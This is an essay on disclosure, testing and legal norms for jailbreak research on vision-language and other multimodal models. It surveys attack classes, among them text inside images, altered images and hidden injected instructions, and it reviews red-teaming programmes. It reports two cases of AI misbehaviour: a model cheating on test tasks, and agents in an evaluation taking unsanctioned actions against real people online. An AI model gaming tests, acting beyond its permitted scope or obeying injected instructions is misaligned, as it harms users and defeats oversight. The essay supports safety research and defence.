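# Disclosure Norms for Jailbreak Research on Multimodal AI Models

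## What multimodal jailbreaks are and where disclosure norms came from

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and audio. The type researchers have attacked most is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model produce content its safeguards should block, such as help with fraud. Disclosure norms are the habits, policies and laws that govern whom the finder of a jailbreak tells, how long the developer gets to respond, and how much the public learns. Most of these norms developed in software security over some thirty years to deal with program bugs. AI researchers have borrowed them, though they fit jailbreaks imperfectly.

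### How a picture reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. In Qwen3-VL, they are a vision encoder, a small network called a merger, and a large language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The encoder turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers), each describing one patch of the picture. The merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of these vectors into one "visual token", a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for pieces of words. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, the visual vectors then enter the language model's context in the same way as word vectors.

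*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a Google model, heavily compresses images. The model divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages them down to a 16 × 16 grid, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Gemma 3's successor allows up to 1,120 tokens per image, and its smallest versions also have an audio encoder that processes sound in 40-millisecond chunks.

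Not every model fits the three-part outline. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one mid-sized model with no separate encoders, in which a single matrix multiplication converts raw image patches into input for the language model. Even in such models, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that the early layers do much of an encoder's work. For speech, these layers progress from acoustic detail to sounds, then words, then sentence meaning.

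Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Vision-language models (VLMs) inherit their refusals mostly from their underlying language model, according to the literature summary in *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), and image inputs open routes that training on text does not cover. Wei and colleagues named the general problem "mismatched generalization", in which a model's abilities extend to new kinds of input but its safety training does not.

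That account is right in outline but too crude in detail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, ran ten VLMs through combinations of eight image conditions and three kinds of query, starting from 472 harmful intents. When the harmful request came as typed text, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time whatever picture came with it. When the typed text was neutral and only the picture was harmful, refusal ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the model. When the picture contained the harmful request as written words, refusal rose again, to between 61% and 100%. So refusal seems to follow words, including words inside a picture, and to respond much less reliably to what a picture depicts. (A refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. A model can fail to refuse and still write something innocuous.)

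Li and colleagues also found that disabling about 88 neurons per model, fewer than one in ten thousand, cut refusals substantially. About five directions in the models' internal representations captured how they handled harmful text, while harmful images needed at least fifty. The gap also appeared in models released as multimodal from the start, which suggests that adding an encoder to a finished language model does not fully explain it.

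Vision-language models (VLMs) often misjudge an unsafe image even when they can identify the dangerous detail in it. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one small region, so that the same request is safe with one image and unsafe with the other. Together, three VLMs wrongly judged an unsafe image safe 78 times. In 61 of those cases, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the dangerous detail. The researchers traced the loss to the step where information passes from the image to the text after it. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) located the problem earlier, in the projection of the image into the language model's space. They found that visual tokens lay further from the model's own vectors for unsafe concepts in successful jailbreaks than in failed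 ones. The two groups studied different failures, so they may both be right. In both accounts, the language model already has the relevant concept of harm, but the image does not activate it strongly enough.

### The classes of attack

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulated 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and weaknesses. Images or video figure in 58 of them and audio in only nine, so what follows rests on much thinner evidence for sound than for pictures. Five classes cover most of the ground:

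- Text shown inside images: the request arrives as a picture of words instead of as typed text.
- Images altered imperceptibly: the attacker changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the model's response.
- Requests divided between image and text: each part looks harmless alone, and only the combination asks for something prohibited.
- Audio: the request arrives as speech or other sound, where safety training is often weaker than for text.
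- Instructions hidden in third-party images: someone plants commands in a picture that another person's AI assistant will later read.

Some attacks are also universal jailbreaks, meaning that they work across a wide range of harmful requests and not only one.

Hidden instructions usually belong to a different category of attack, prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards, whereas in a prompt injection, material the model reads, such as a web page or a picture, turns the model against the user's purpose. An injection can make an assistant leak a calendar without producing any prohibited content. Jain and colleagues therefore separate attacks on safety from attacks on control, while conceding that a single attack can do both. The category depends on whose wishes the attack overrides rather than on the technique, since an imperceptibly altered image can be used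 for either kind of attack.

In attacks on image generators, the input is often plain text and the prohibited content is the output image, which in the worst cases is illegal even to possess. Jain and colleagues excluded multimodal systems without a language model at the core, so their counts don't cover many of these generators. As single models learn both to read and to generate images, it is getting harder to separate attacks on image generation from attacks on image reading, but testers still need to know which kind they have found because the evidence and legal risk differ.

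### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

Security engineers, safety engineers and AI researchers use different terms, and a report that uses the wrong one can reach the wrong team. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, has the most usable set of definitions. The examples in the table are illustrative, except for the detergent pod, which comes from the image pairs of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues.

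| Term | Meaning | Multimodal example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that let someone or something violate a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other unwanted effects | A model refuses a typed request and answers the same request when it arrives as a picture of text |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the language of software security | An assistant with access to a user's email obeys instructions hidden in a picture on a web page |
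| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the language of safety engineering | A model judges a photograph safe although it shows a detergent pod on a child's saucer |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A fraudster uses a picture-based jailbreak to write messages that cost someone their savings |

"Vulnerability" and "hazard" have almost the same definition here, and differ mainly in who uses them. A policy violation is enough to count as an incident, so a jailbreak that succeeds on a public service could be one even if nobody is harmed.

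"Flaw" is the umbrella term, adopted because "vulnerability" proved too narrow. In the catalogue that software security uses, a vulnerability is a weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot can explain how to commit a crime without damaging any of these. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of a model's design. This definition depends on the developer having stated an intent and scope. The later definition by Longpre and colleagues also accepts implicit policies, so a finder has something to cite when the developer has written nothing down.

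### How software security came to coordinate

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through the early internet. Within days Scherlis and Squires, two of the people involved in the response, sent a memo to the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency, recommending a team on duty around the clock. According to Communications of the ACM, the memo led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced the team a month later, with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. That centre, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), became the standard go-between for people who find bugs and the companies that must fix them.

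For some years, details of security holes circulated mainly on closed mailing lists of experts. Bugtraq, an open mailing list, broke with that practice in 1993. It followed the principle of full disclosure, which meant publishing what was known about a weakness so that everyone could act on it. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999) argued against quiet reporting on the grounds that the honest person who reports a hole may not be the first to have found it, and that attack code often surfaces while the vendor is still working on a patch. Critics answered that publication armed attackers faster than overworked administrators could respond. Rauch was hardly neutral, since he had co-founded the company that maintained Bugtraq, but he granted that published attack code could do major damage. He also noted that even Bugtraq encouraged its members to warn vendors before posting.

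CERT/CC (2000) set out the compromise in a policy it adopted in October 2000. The centre passed each report to the affected vendors as soon as practical and told the public after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Active exploitation could shorten the period, and a problem that required changing a technical standard could lengthen it. The centre credited finders unless they asked otherwise, and it would not withhold information supplied by a vendor just because the vendor disagreed with its assessment.

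Arguments about AI still rely mainly on two of the centre's reasons. It refused to distribute exploits, the working attack code, because in its experience the number of people they helped was small compared with the number malicious users harmed. It also refused to stay silent indefinitely, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must go public to make the vendor act. Disclosing vulnerabilities by a deadline while withholding exploits addresses both concerns.

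The dispute over disclosure continued into the 2000s. According to an online archive on *vulnerability disclosure policy*, Scott Culp, the founder of Microsoft's security response centre, wrote an essay against "information anarchy" in 2001, and security professionals at a 2003 Stanford conference agreed that whoever finds a flaw should tell the vendor privately first and allow at least some time for a patch. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of silence is an embargo. Governments later wrote coordinated disclosure into rules. Cattell and colleagues report that US civilian agencies must have vulnerability disclosure policies and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated process.

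### GPT-2 and the borrowed vocabulary

The language of disclosure entered AI with GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) of its larger versions, citing the risk of mass-produced fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, showed that OpenAI's critics also drew on software security norms. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model, partly to prove that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that software embargoes often last about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several.

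Both sides were stretching the analogy with software. In software, the finder and the vendor are usually different parties, and the secret is a defect that a patch can remove. With GPT-2, OpenAI was both parties, the secret was the product itself, and there was no patch to wait for. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that conclusions from software need not carry over to AI, where publication may help defenders less. A jailbreak is closer to the software case than GPT-2 was, because an outsider finds a defect and a developer can do something about it, but the developer's options are less like those of a software vendor.

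### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A jailbreak succeeds with some probability, whereas a typical software exploit either compromises a system or doesn't, and anyone with the right version can check. Cattell and colleagues point out that AI models have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests sent as text alone and 76.9% when a harmful image came with them, a difference of about 14 percentage points. Because the model didn't refuse about one in eleven text-only requests, a screenshot of a single success wouldn't show that the image had any effect. To show that, the finder needs a success rate with the image and a baseline rate without it.

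A fix also rarely removes the whole class of vulnerability. Shevlane and Dafoe describe software patches as often easy to write and ready within weeks, and say they "fully resolve the vulnerability". Developers can retrain a model, change its architecture or narrow its purpose, but each remedy leaves part of the problem in place. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues strengthened the weak link they had found between image and text, they recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while four alternative methods recovered at most 18. The defence by Wang and colleagues does better on its own benchmark. For one model, it cut the success rate of text-in-image attacks that sought malicious software from about 70% to about 13%, a large improvement that still let some attacks through. Even a good fix to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, does not reach the copies people already have.

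Cattell and colleagues observe that users of hosted models often can't see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the provider can reproduce a flaw once it has been fixed. A finder who kept poor records may be unable to show later that the flaw existed.

Finally, the same attack may work on rival products, which researchers call transfer. Competing models share methods, training data and sometimes parts. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 come from different companies, but Qwen3-VL's vision encoder started from public SigLIP-2 checkpoints, and Gemma 3 uses an encoder from the same SigLIP family. These similarities don't prove that an attack will transfer, and researchers have to test how often attacks do. A software vendor can look up whether its product contains a faulty library, but with a jailbreak, nobody knows at the outset which developers are affected. Longpre and colleagues found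 that the finder must report to each developer separately because recipients don't pass reports on by default.

Each of these differences complicates a different stage of the work, and the stages follow a rough order. Someone chooses the testers, who secure legal permission. They look for a flaw, show that it is real, and report it to those who can fix it. The finder and developer agree on an embargo and on what stays confidential. The developer grades the severity and changes the deployed model. The next step is deciding what to publish and what to withhold, followed by the slower work of turning single findings into benchmarks, standards and law.

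## Choosing who should do the testing

Six kinds of tester look for jailbreaks in multimodal models: the developer's own staff, specialists under contract, independent researchers, government institutes, entrants in open competitions, and automated systems. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by how independent they are of the developer. In-house staff are first-party, contractors are second-party, and people with no contract are third-party, with grey areas between these categories. A government institute probably falls in a grey area, because it doesn't work for the developer but needs the developer's goodwill to see anything beyond the public product.

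The entries below are typical cases, and those on cost are rough judgements rather than published prices.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skills | Cost | Freedom to publish | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Everything, including unreleased versions | Lowest | Deep knowledge of the system, patchy knowledge of languages and subjects | Salaries, then cheap to repeat | Employer decides | Testing what the company already worries about |
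| Contracted specialists | Whatever the contract grants, often before release | Partial, since the developer pays and sets the scope | Practised attackers | High per engagement | Often needs the developer's approval | Missing what lies outside the scope |
| Independent researchers | Usually the public product | High | Very mixed, including skills nobody thought to hire | Low for the developer, borne by the researcher | Greatest, within the law and the terms of service | Telling one developer, or nobody |
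| Government institutes | Special access by agreement | High, but access depends on cooperation | Strong on security and weapons | Public money | Limited by agreements and secrecy | Concentrating on national security |
| Open competitions | A chosen target, sometimes with its parameters | High for entrants, though organisers set the task | Many approaches at once | Small prizes plus organisers' time | Often part of the reward | Optimising for the scoring rule |
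| Automated systems | Whatever the operator supplies | Same as the operator's | Volume and persistence, weak on cultural context | Large computing bills, little per extra attempt | Operator decides | Missing attacks unlike those they learned from |

### What developers and their contractors cover

In-house testing follows the company's priorities, and images can rank low among them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a model family whose flagship is Sol. Before release, OpenAI forecast how often Sol would produce prohibited content by having it answer the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations, excluding all multimodal ones. It tested images separately, reported the results in a couple of sentences and one table, and concluded that the new models do about as well as the old ones. By contrast, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which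 it scored on cybersecurity tasks. That may well be the right priority for preventing catastrophes, but it leaves a lot of image testing for outsiders to do.

Automated search usually extends the in-house team. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced an AI model trained for red teaming, or testing a system by acting as an adversary would. OpenAI built it because existing methods didn't scale. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, so OpenAI used a wider mix of techniques to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% under the jailbreak at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% applies only to that attack, and human testers found others.

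Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI let them see the reasoning of its safety monitor and the live verdicts of its safety classifiers (separate AI systems that screen inputs and outputs). Most had worked on earlier launches, so they didn't have to learn the system from scratch. OpenAI directed them to look for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology, so they were not looking for narrower weaknesses in how the model reads pictures.

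Outside evaluators who depend on a developer for access may also need its approval to publish. METR (2026), which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, examined Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. METR still reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating on test tasks in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same setup. So requiring approval doesn't rule out criticism, but readers can't tell what else METR might have written without it.

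Some developers will no longer be able to rely only on their own staff. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, an Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 will require yearly independent safety audits of AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### An open competition: ATLAS 2025

The ATLAS Challenge 2025 invited the public to attack vision-language models with combinations of pictures and text. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86 teams registered for the three-week first round. The organisers picked 180 harmful requests, 30 from each of six risk categories, and each team submitted an image and a text for every request. The targets were two small open-weight models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. The top 20 teams went on to a second round, with requests from six harder categories and a third model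 whose internals the organisers kept hidden.

Another AI model judged each answer, counting an attack as a success if the output was harmful and on topic. A team's score was its attack success rate, averaged over the target models. The 20 qualifying teams scored between 50.00% and 96.95% in the first round. In the second round, the 19 valid scores ranged from 17.11% to 93.56%, and the median fell from about 78% to 64%.

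The rankings also changed a lot between rounds: the first-round winner came ninth in the second, and the second-round winner had come fifteenth in the first. This is a reason for caution about hiring testers based on a leaderboard. However, the organisers changed both the requests and the set of targets, and teams could rework their methods between rounds, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each change affected the rankings. The scores are also weak evidence about commercial services, which surround the model with classifiers, and a yes-or-no AI judge may reward answers that look harmful but would be no use to a criminal.

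Still, the competition was cheap, with $2,500 in total prizes bringing the organisers weeks of work from dozens of teams with different ideas. Ying and colleagues released the code and data openly, and the organisers invited the top three teams to present their methods at a workshop. Rules like these attract academics, who value publication more than the prize, but they make the format unsuitable for any harm where a successful entry is itself dangerous.

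### A government institute: the GPT-5.6 Sol tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Sol's safeguards in several rounds. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and the institute tried again. OpenAI reported at launch, on 9 July 2026, that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round so far. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

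The testers who succeeded "within hours" could read OpenAI's exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' live verdicts, none of which a real attacker would have. The result shows that skilled people with that access could beat the defences quickly and repeatedly, but not how long a criminal with an ordinary account would need. It also doesn't show that the institute outperformed the four private organisations, because OpenAI reports only that it mitigated everything they found and doesn't list their findings.

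There was a precedent with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for that model. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

Outsiders have little to check OpenAI's GPT-5.6 account against. UK AISI published its own post on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, but as of autumn 2026 its blog listed no post on the Sol jailbreaks. The public has only OpenAI's summary of an outside body's findings about its product, though that summary does include a result embarrassing to OpenAI. It covers cybersecurity and doesn't mention image attacks, so for multimodal work the tests are useful mainly as evidence about testers.

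### The argument that in-house evaluation is not enough

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, makes the general case for outside testers. Longpre and Appel, one of the co-authors, summarise the argument, which starts from harm that general-purpose AI already causes, such as bad mental health advice and non-consensual intimate imagery. The intimate imagery is a multimodal problem.

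The next premise is that developers miss important flaws, or fix them late, unless outsiders report them regularly. Recent cases support it. Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that its own teams, private organisations and two governments spent thousands of hours red teaming its model Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The US government later learned of a narrower one, which *Policy Pulse* attributes to Amazon, though Anthropic considered the finding minor. But Amazon and UK AISI are large, expert organisations, and UK AISI had privileged access to Sol, so neither case shows that a graduate student with a public account would have found the same things. The better argument for independent researchers is probably their variety, since there are thousands of them and they know languages, subcultures and subjects that no single company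 hires for.

Longpre and Appel also hold that flaws often transfer between similar systems. If so, a report is useful to more than its first recipient. The ATLAS results offer some evidence of transfer. The second-round winner averaged a 93.56% success rate across three models, and if that is a plain average, its attacks must have succeeded at least 80% of the time on the model whose internals were hidden. These results cover one team's attacks on three models and don't show how well the attacks would transfer to a defended commercial product.

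The last premise is that researchers face barriers to reporting flaws. Terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which deters researchers who fear legal action. There is also no established way to pass a finding to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel write that, as a result, many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer. They give no count of unreported flaws, and one would be hard to obtain.

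The 34 authors conclude that developers should promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a safe harbour), accept standard flaw reports, pay bounties, and support a centre that routes reports to every affected party. Some authors are from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell the kind of reporting platform the proposal calls for, and others are from Google and Microsoft, which would bear the costs. The argument supports giving outsiders protection and a place to report, but it doesn't establish that every test should be open to everyone.

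### The case for vetting

Some tests produce dangerous results when they succeed. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent then has the explanation, and someone could steal it from the tester's laptop. For this reason, OpenAI has shared its scenarios for novel biological threats only with selected third parties, whose input helped it write six proxy tasks for testing its defences. Testing tools can also be dangerous to share. The live classifier verdicts that helped UK AISI work so fast would help an attacker just as much, so a developer can offer them only to a few trusted teams.

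Vetting can work for more than a handful of people. OpenAI runs programmes that verify the identity of security researchers and the credentials of life-science organisations, then relax some restrictions for them. It still monitors their use and blocks the highest-risk requests. The programmes are for defensive and laboratory work rather than red teaming, but developers could use the same checks to vet testers.

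Even a trusted tester working with lowered safeguards needs a sealed environment and someone watching it. In summer 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers switched off. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI says the evaluation began on 25 July and the institute informed the company on 3 August.

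The main objection to vetting is that whoever controls the list can leave out critics, and a small circle will share blind spots. This seems right, and is a reason to have a government institute or another body outside the company choose some testers. But vetting conflicts with openness less than it appears to, because a developer can restrict deliberate tests for weapons content to vetted testers and still accept reports from anybody. It needs to accept such reports anyway, since people sometimes come across dangerous output by accident.

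### What image work demands

Much harmful imagery is harmful only to people who understand its references. A gesture, a number or a cartoon animal may be a slur in one country and mean nothing in a neighbouring one. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) describes how content moderators work across cultures and have to catch coded references, often within 10 to 30 seconds. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) gives cultural differences as one reason why automation hasn't replaced human reviewers. Both works concern moderation, but testing models requires the same judgement. A test of memes in six languages needs judges for each language who also know the local politics, and fluent translators may not be enough.

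Weapons content needs expert graders; for example, a chemist has to grade pictures with chemical content. Non-experts tend to count a confident wrong answer as a success. Worse, they can overlook a dull-looking diagram that supplies the one step a novice was missing. OpenAI had specialists in biology and cybersecurity check the examples it used to evaluate its monitors, and it set specific grading criteria for the private red teams.

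### Harm to the people who look

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reported that researchers had done little empirical work on the psychological effects of red teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects the existing evidence. Red teamers have described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. These accounts come from interviews and the press, so they can't show how common such effects are. Participants in an Anthropic study, by contrast, felt positive about the work.

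Pendse and colleagues think red teaming adds a strain that moderation lacks, because a red teamer plays the abuser and helps create the material, whereas a moderator looks at what others made. They cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed real signs of stress, although they knew nobody was being hurt. The effect was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text. The experiment is an analogy, and nobody seems to have measured this added strain in red teamers themselves.

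Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company and found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content every day had more distress and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it weekly, monthly or less. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the exposure caused the distress, but the high response rate makes it less likely that the result comes from the most troubled workers choosing to reply.

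Blurring images or showing them in greyscale is an obvious way to protect testers, but it did poorly in tests. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, had 309 people judge a set of mostly disturbing pictures in original form, blurred or in greyscale. Mood, anxiety and intrusive memories were about the same in all three groups. A second experiment, in which 365 people chose their own format, again found no benefit for mood or anxiety. People who saw blurred pictures reported trying hard to imagine the missing detail, which might be why blurring didn't help. Most participants were not professional moderators and saw only 32 pictures, so months of daily work could turn out differently, but a manager shouldn't count a blur filter as adequate protection.

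Other measures have some support or cost little. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the researchers gave explicit warnings, paid for time rather than quotas, and let reviewers preview a transcript and skip it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* adds breaks, mood monitoring and letting people choose topics within their own tolerance. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that the most promising step is to rotate people so that nobody sees the worst material every day. The moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress, and those who worried about the services' confidentiality were worse off on every measure. Red teamers often have to keep their findings secret, so their agreements should state explicitly that they may talk to a therapist.

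### Matching testers to harms

A workable rule is to open each test to the widest group that can lawfully and safely possess the results of a successful jailbreak, and to include people who can recognise a success. If nobody can possess the results without harming someone, the test has to change.

**Hateful memes.** A hateful image made in testing adds little to what already exists, so many people can be allowed to test, subject to local hate speech law. Independent researchers and competitions suit this work well because the main difficulty is knowing what a symbol means to the people it targets. The developer can pay contractors to fill gaps in language and region, and use automated systems to generate variations once a person has identified a pattern. People from the targeted group are often the best judges and also the most exposed to harm, so the work should be voluntary, and they should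 be able to skip items and rotate off it.

A leaked success from testing for chemical weapons content could help someone kill. The developer should limit deliberate tests to its own staff, vetted chemists under contract and a government institute, all working in a sealed environment with as few graders as possible. Where they can, testers should use proxy tasks, which require similar skills but don't produce a usable recipe. Automated systems can make the attempts if the outputs go only to those graders. The developer should never open this testing to a public competition. An independent researcher who sees a model begin to answer such a request should stop and report it, rather than seek a complete answer as proof.

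**Sexual images of real people.** A successful test of an image generator creates the abusive picture, which wrongs the person shown even if the file never leaves the laboratory. A small in-house or contracted team should therefore do the testing, using invented faces or the likenesses of adults who have agreed in writing. Invented faces are safer, but testing with them can't show whether the system protects a particular celebrity. A classifier can check most outputs before anyone looks at them, and the team can delete the images once it has recorded the result. A competition would produce many more images, so outsiders should be limited to reporting what they come across. Consent can't make testing for sexual images of children acceptable, and only testers with specific legal authorisation may do it.

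## Getting legal permission to test

A tester faces four legal risks. To open an account, the tester must accept terms of service that usually prohibit jailbreaks. Getting past a safeguard might count as unauthorised access to a computer, or as breaking a technical lock on copyrighted material. A successful test may also leave the tester with a file that is a crime to possess. A developer can remove the first risk by changing its terms, but it cannot give permission to possess an illegal file.

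### Terms of service and closed accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The terms for popular systems prohibited jailbreaks, and anyone who broke those terms could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Some companies had safe harbours, but these covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. A researcher could therefore expect protection for showing that a chatbot leaked other people's files, but not for showing that a doctored photograph made it write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also kept the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith.

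In practice, the more likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended their co-author Reid Southen, an artist, without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced other people's work. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

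It is hard to tell how common this is, because the authors kept most cases anonymous and based their account of researchers' experiences on informal conversations, which miss anyone the legal risk put off entirely. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But they observed that researchers who fear repercussions may stick to text and avoid provocative visual outputs. If so, the rules discourage people from testing image generators.

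Downloading an open-weight model avoids the account problem, which is one reason so much of the research used Meta's Llama models. The other risks remain, because the model still comes with a licence, and a law against possessing certain images also applies to those made on the tester's own computer.

### Computer misuse law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. Prosecutors can bring charges under it and companies can sue. Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could use it against someone who reached a model in an unintended way, though they concede that applying it to attacks on AI is legally complicated.

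The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his own valid login to search a database for an improper purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts that are open. By analogy, a paying user who uploads an adversarial image through the ordinary interface has a decent defence. Someone who borrows another person's login, or opens a new account after a ban, has a weaker one. It is uncertain how far a court would apply this reasoning to jailbreaks.

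Testing for prompt injection needs more care than testing for jailbreaks. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant open a stranger's email, the tester has reached data that its owner never agreed to share. Testers should therefore own every account, mailbox and web page involved.

Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". A prompt injection that leaks emails fits that wording, but a jailbreak that produces hate speech may not, because it doesn't compromise the computer's security. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. That was a defendant's tactic in a commercial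 dispute, which is very different from suing a graduate student, but a cautious university lawyer would still take it into account.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no general defence for people who test systems in the public interest. In *Amendment 360*, a speech in the House of Lords, Holmes called for a defence covering legitimate cybersecurity work. He complained that the Act was a response to attacks on telephone exchanges, and that a review under way since 2021 had not changed the law. The government has since announced AI security plans that include "tweaks to legislation", according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The plans give testers no legal protection, so written authorisation from the system's owner remains their best safeguard in Britain.

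### Copyright law and technical locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 with copy protection in mind. The argument against a jailbreaker would be that a model's safeguards are such a measure, since software and other copyrighted works lie behind them. A company can sue under section 1201, and a wilful violation for financial gain can be a crime.

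Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, can grant exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already had one when a petitioner asked for another to let researchers investigate bias and similar problems in generative AI. The Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that an exemption would not remove the obstacles, which came from companies' control over their own platforms, through measures such as account suspensions.

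The refusal leaves open whether jailbreaking breaches section 1201, so a company's written promise not to bring such a claim is still worth having. The exemptions from that round run until October 2027. Any new petition for AI research would appear on the Copyright Office's docket for the next round, which testers who depend on this point should check before they start.

### What a safe harbour can promise

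Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal commitment and a technical one. The legal commitment was that a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research within its disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under computer misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. The technical commitment was that the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would stay within scope, report what they found promptly, and leave other people's data alone.

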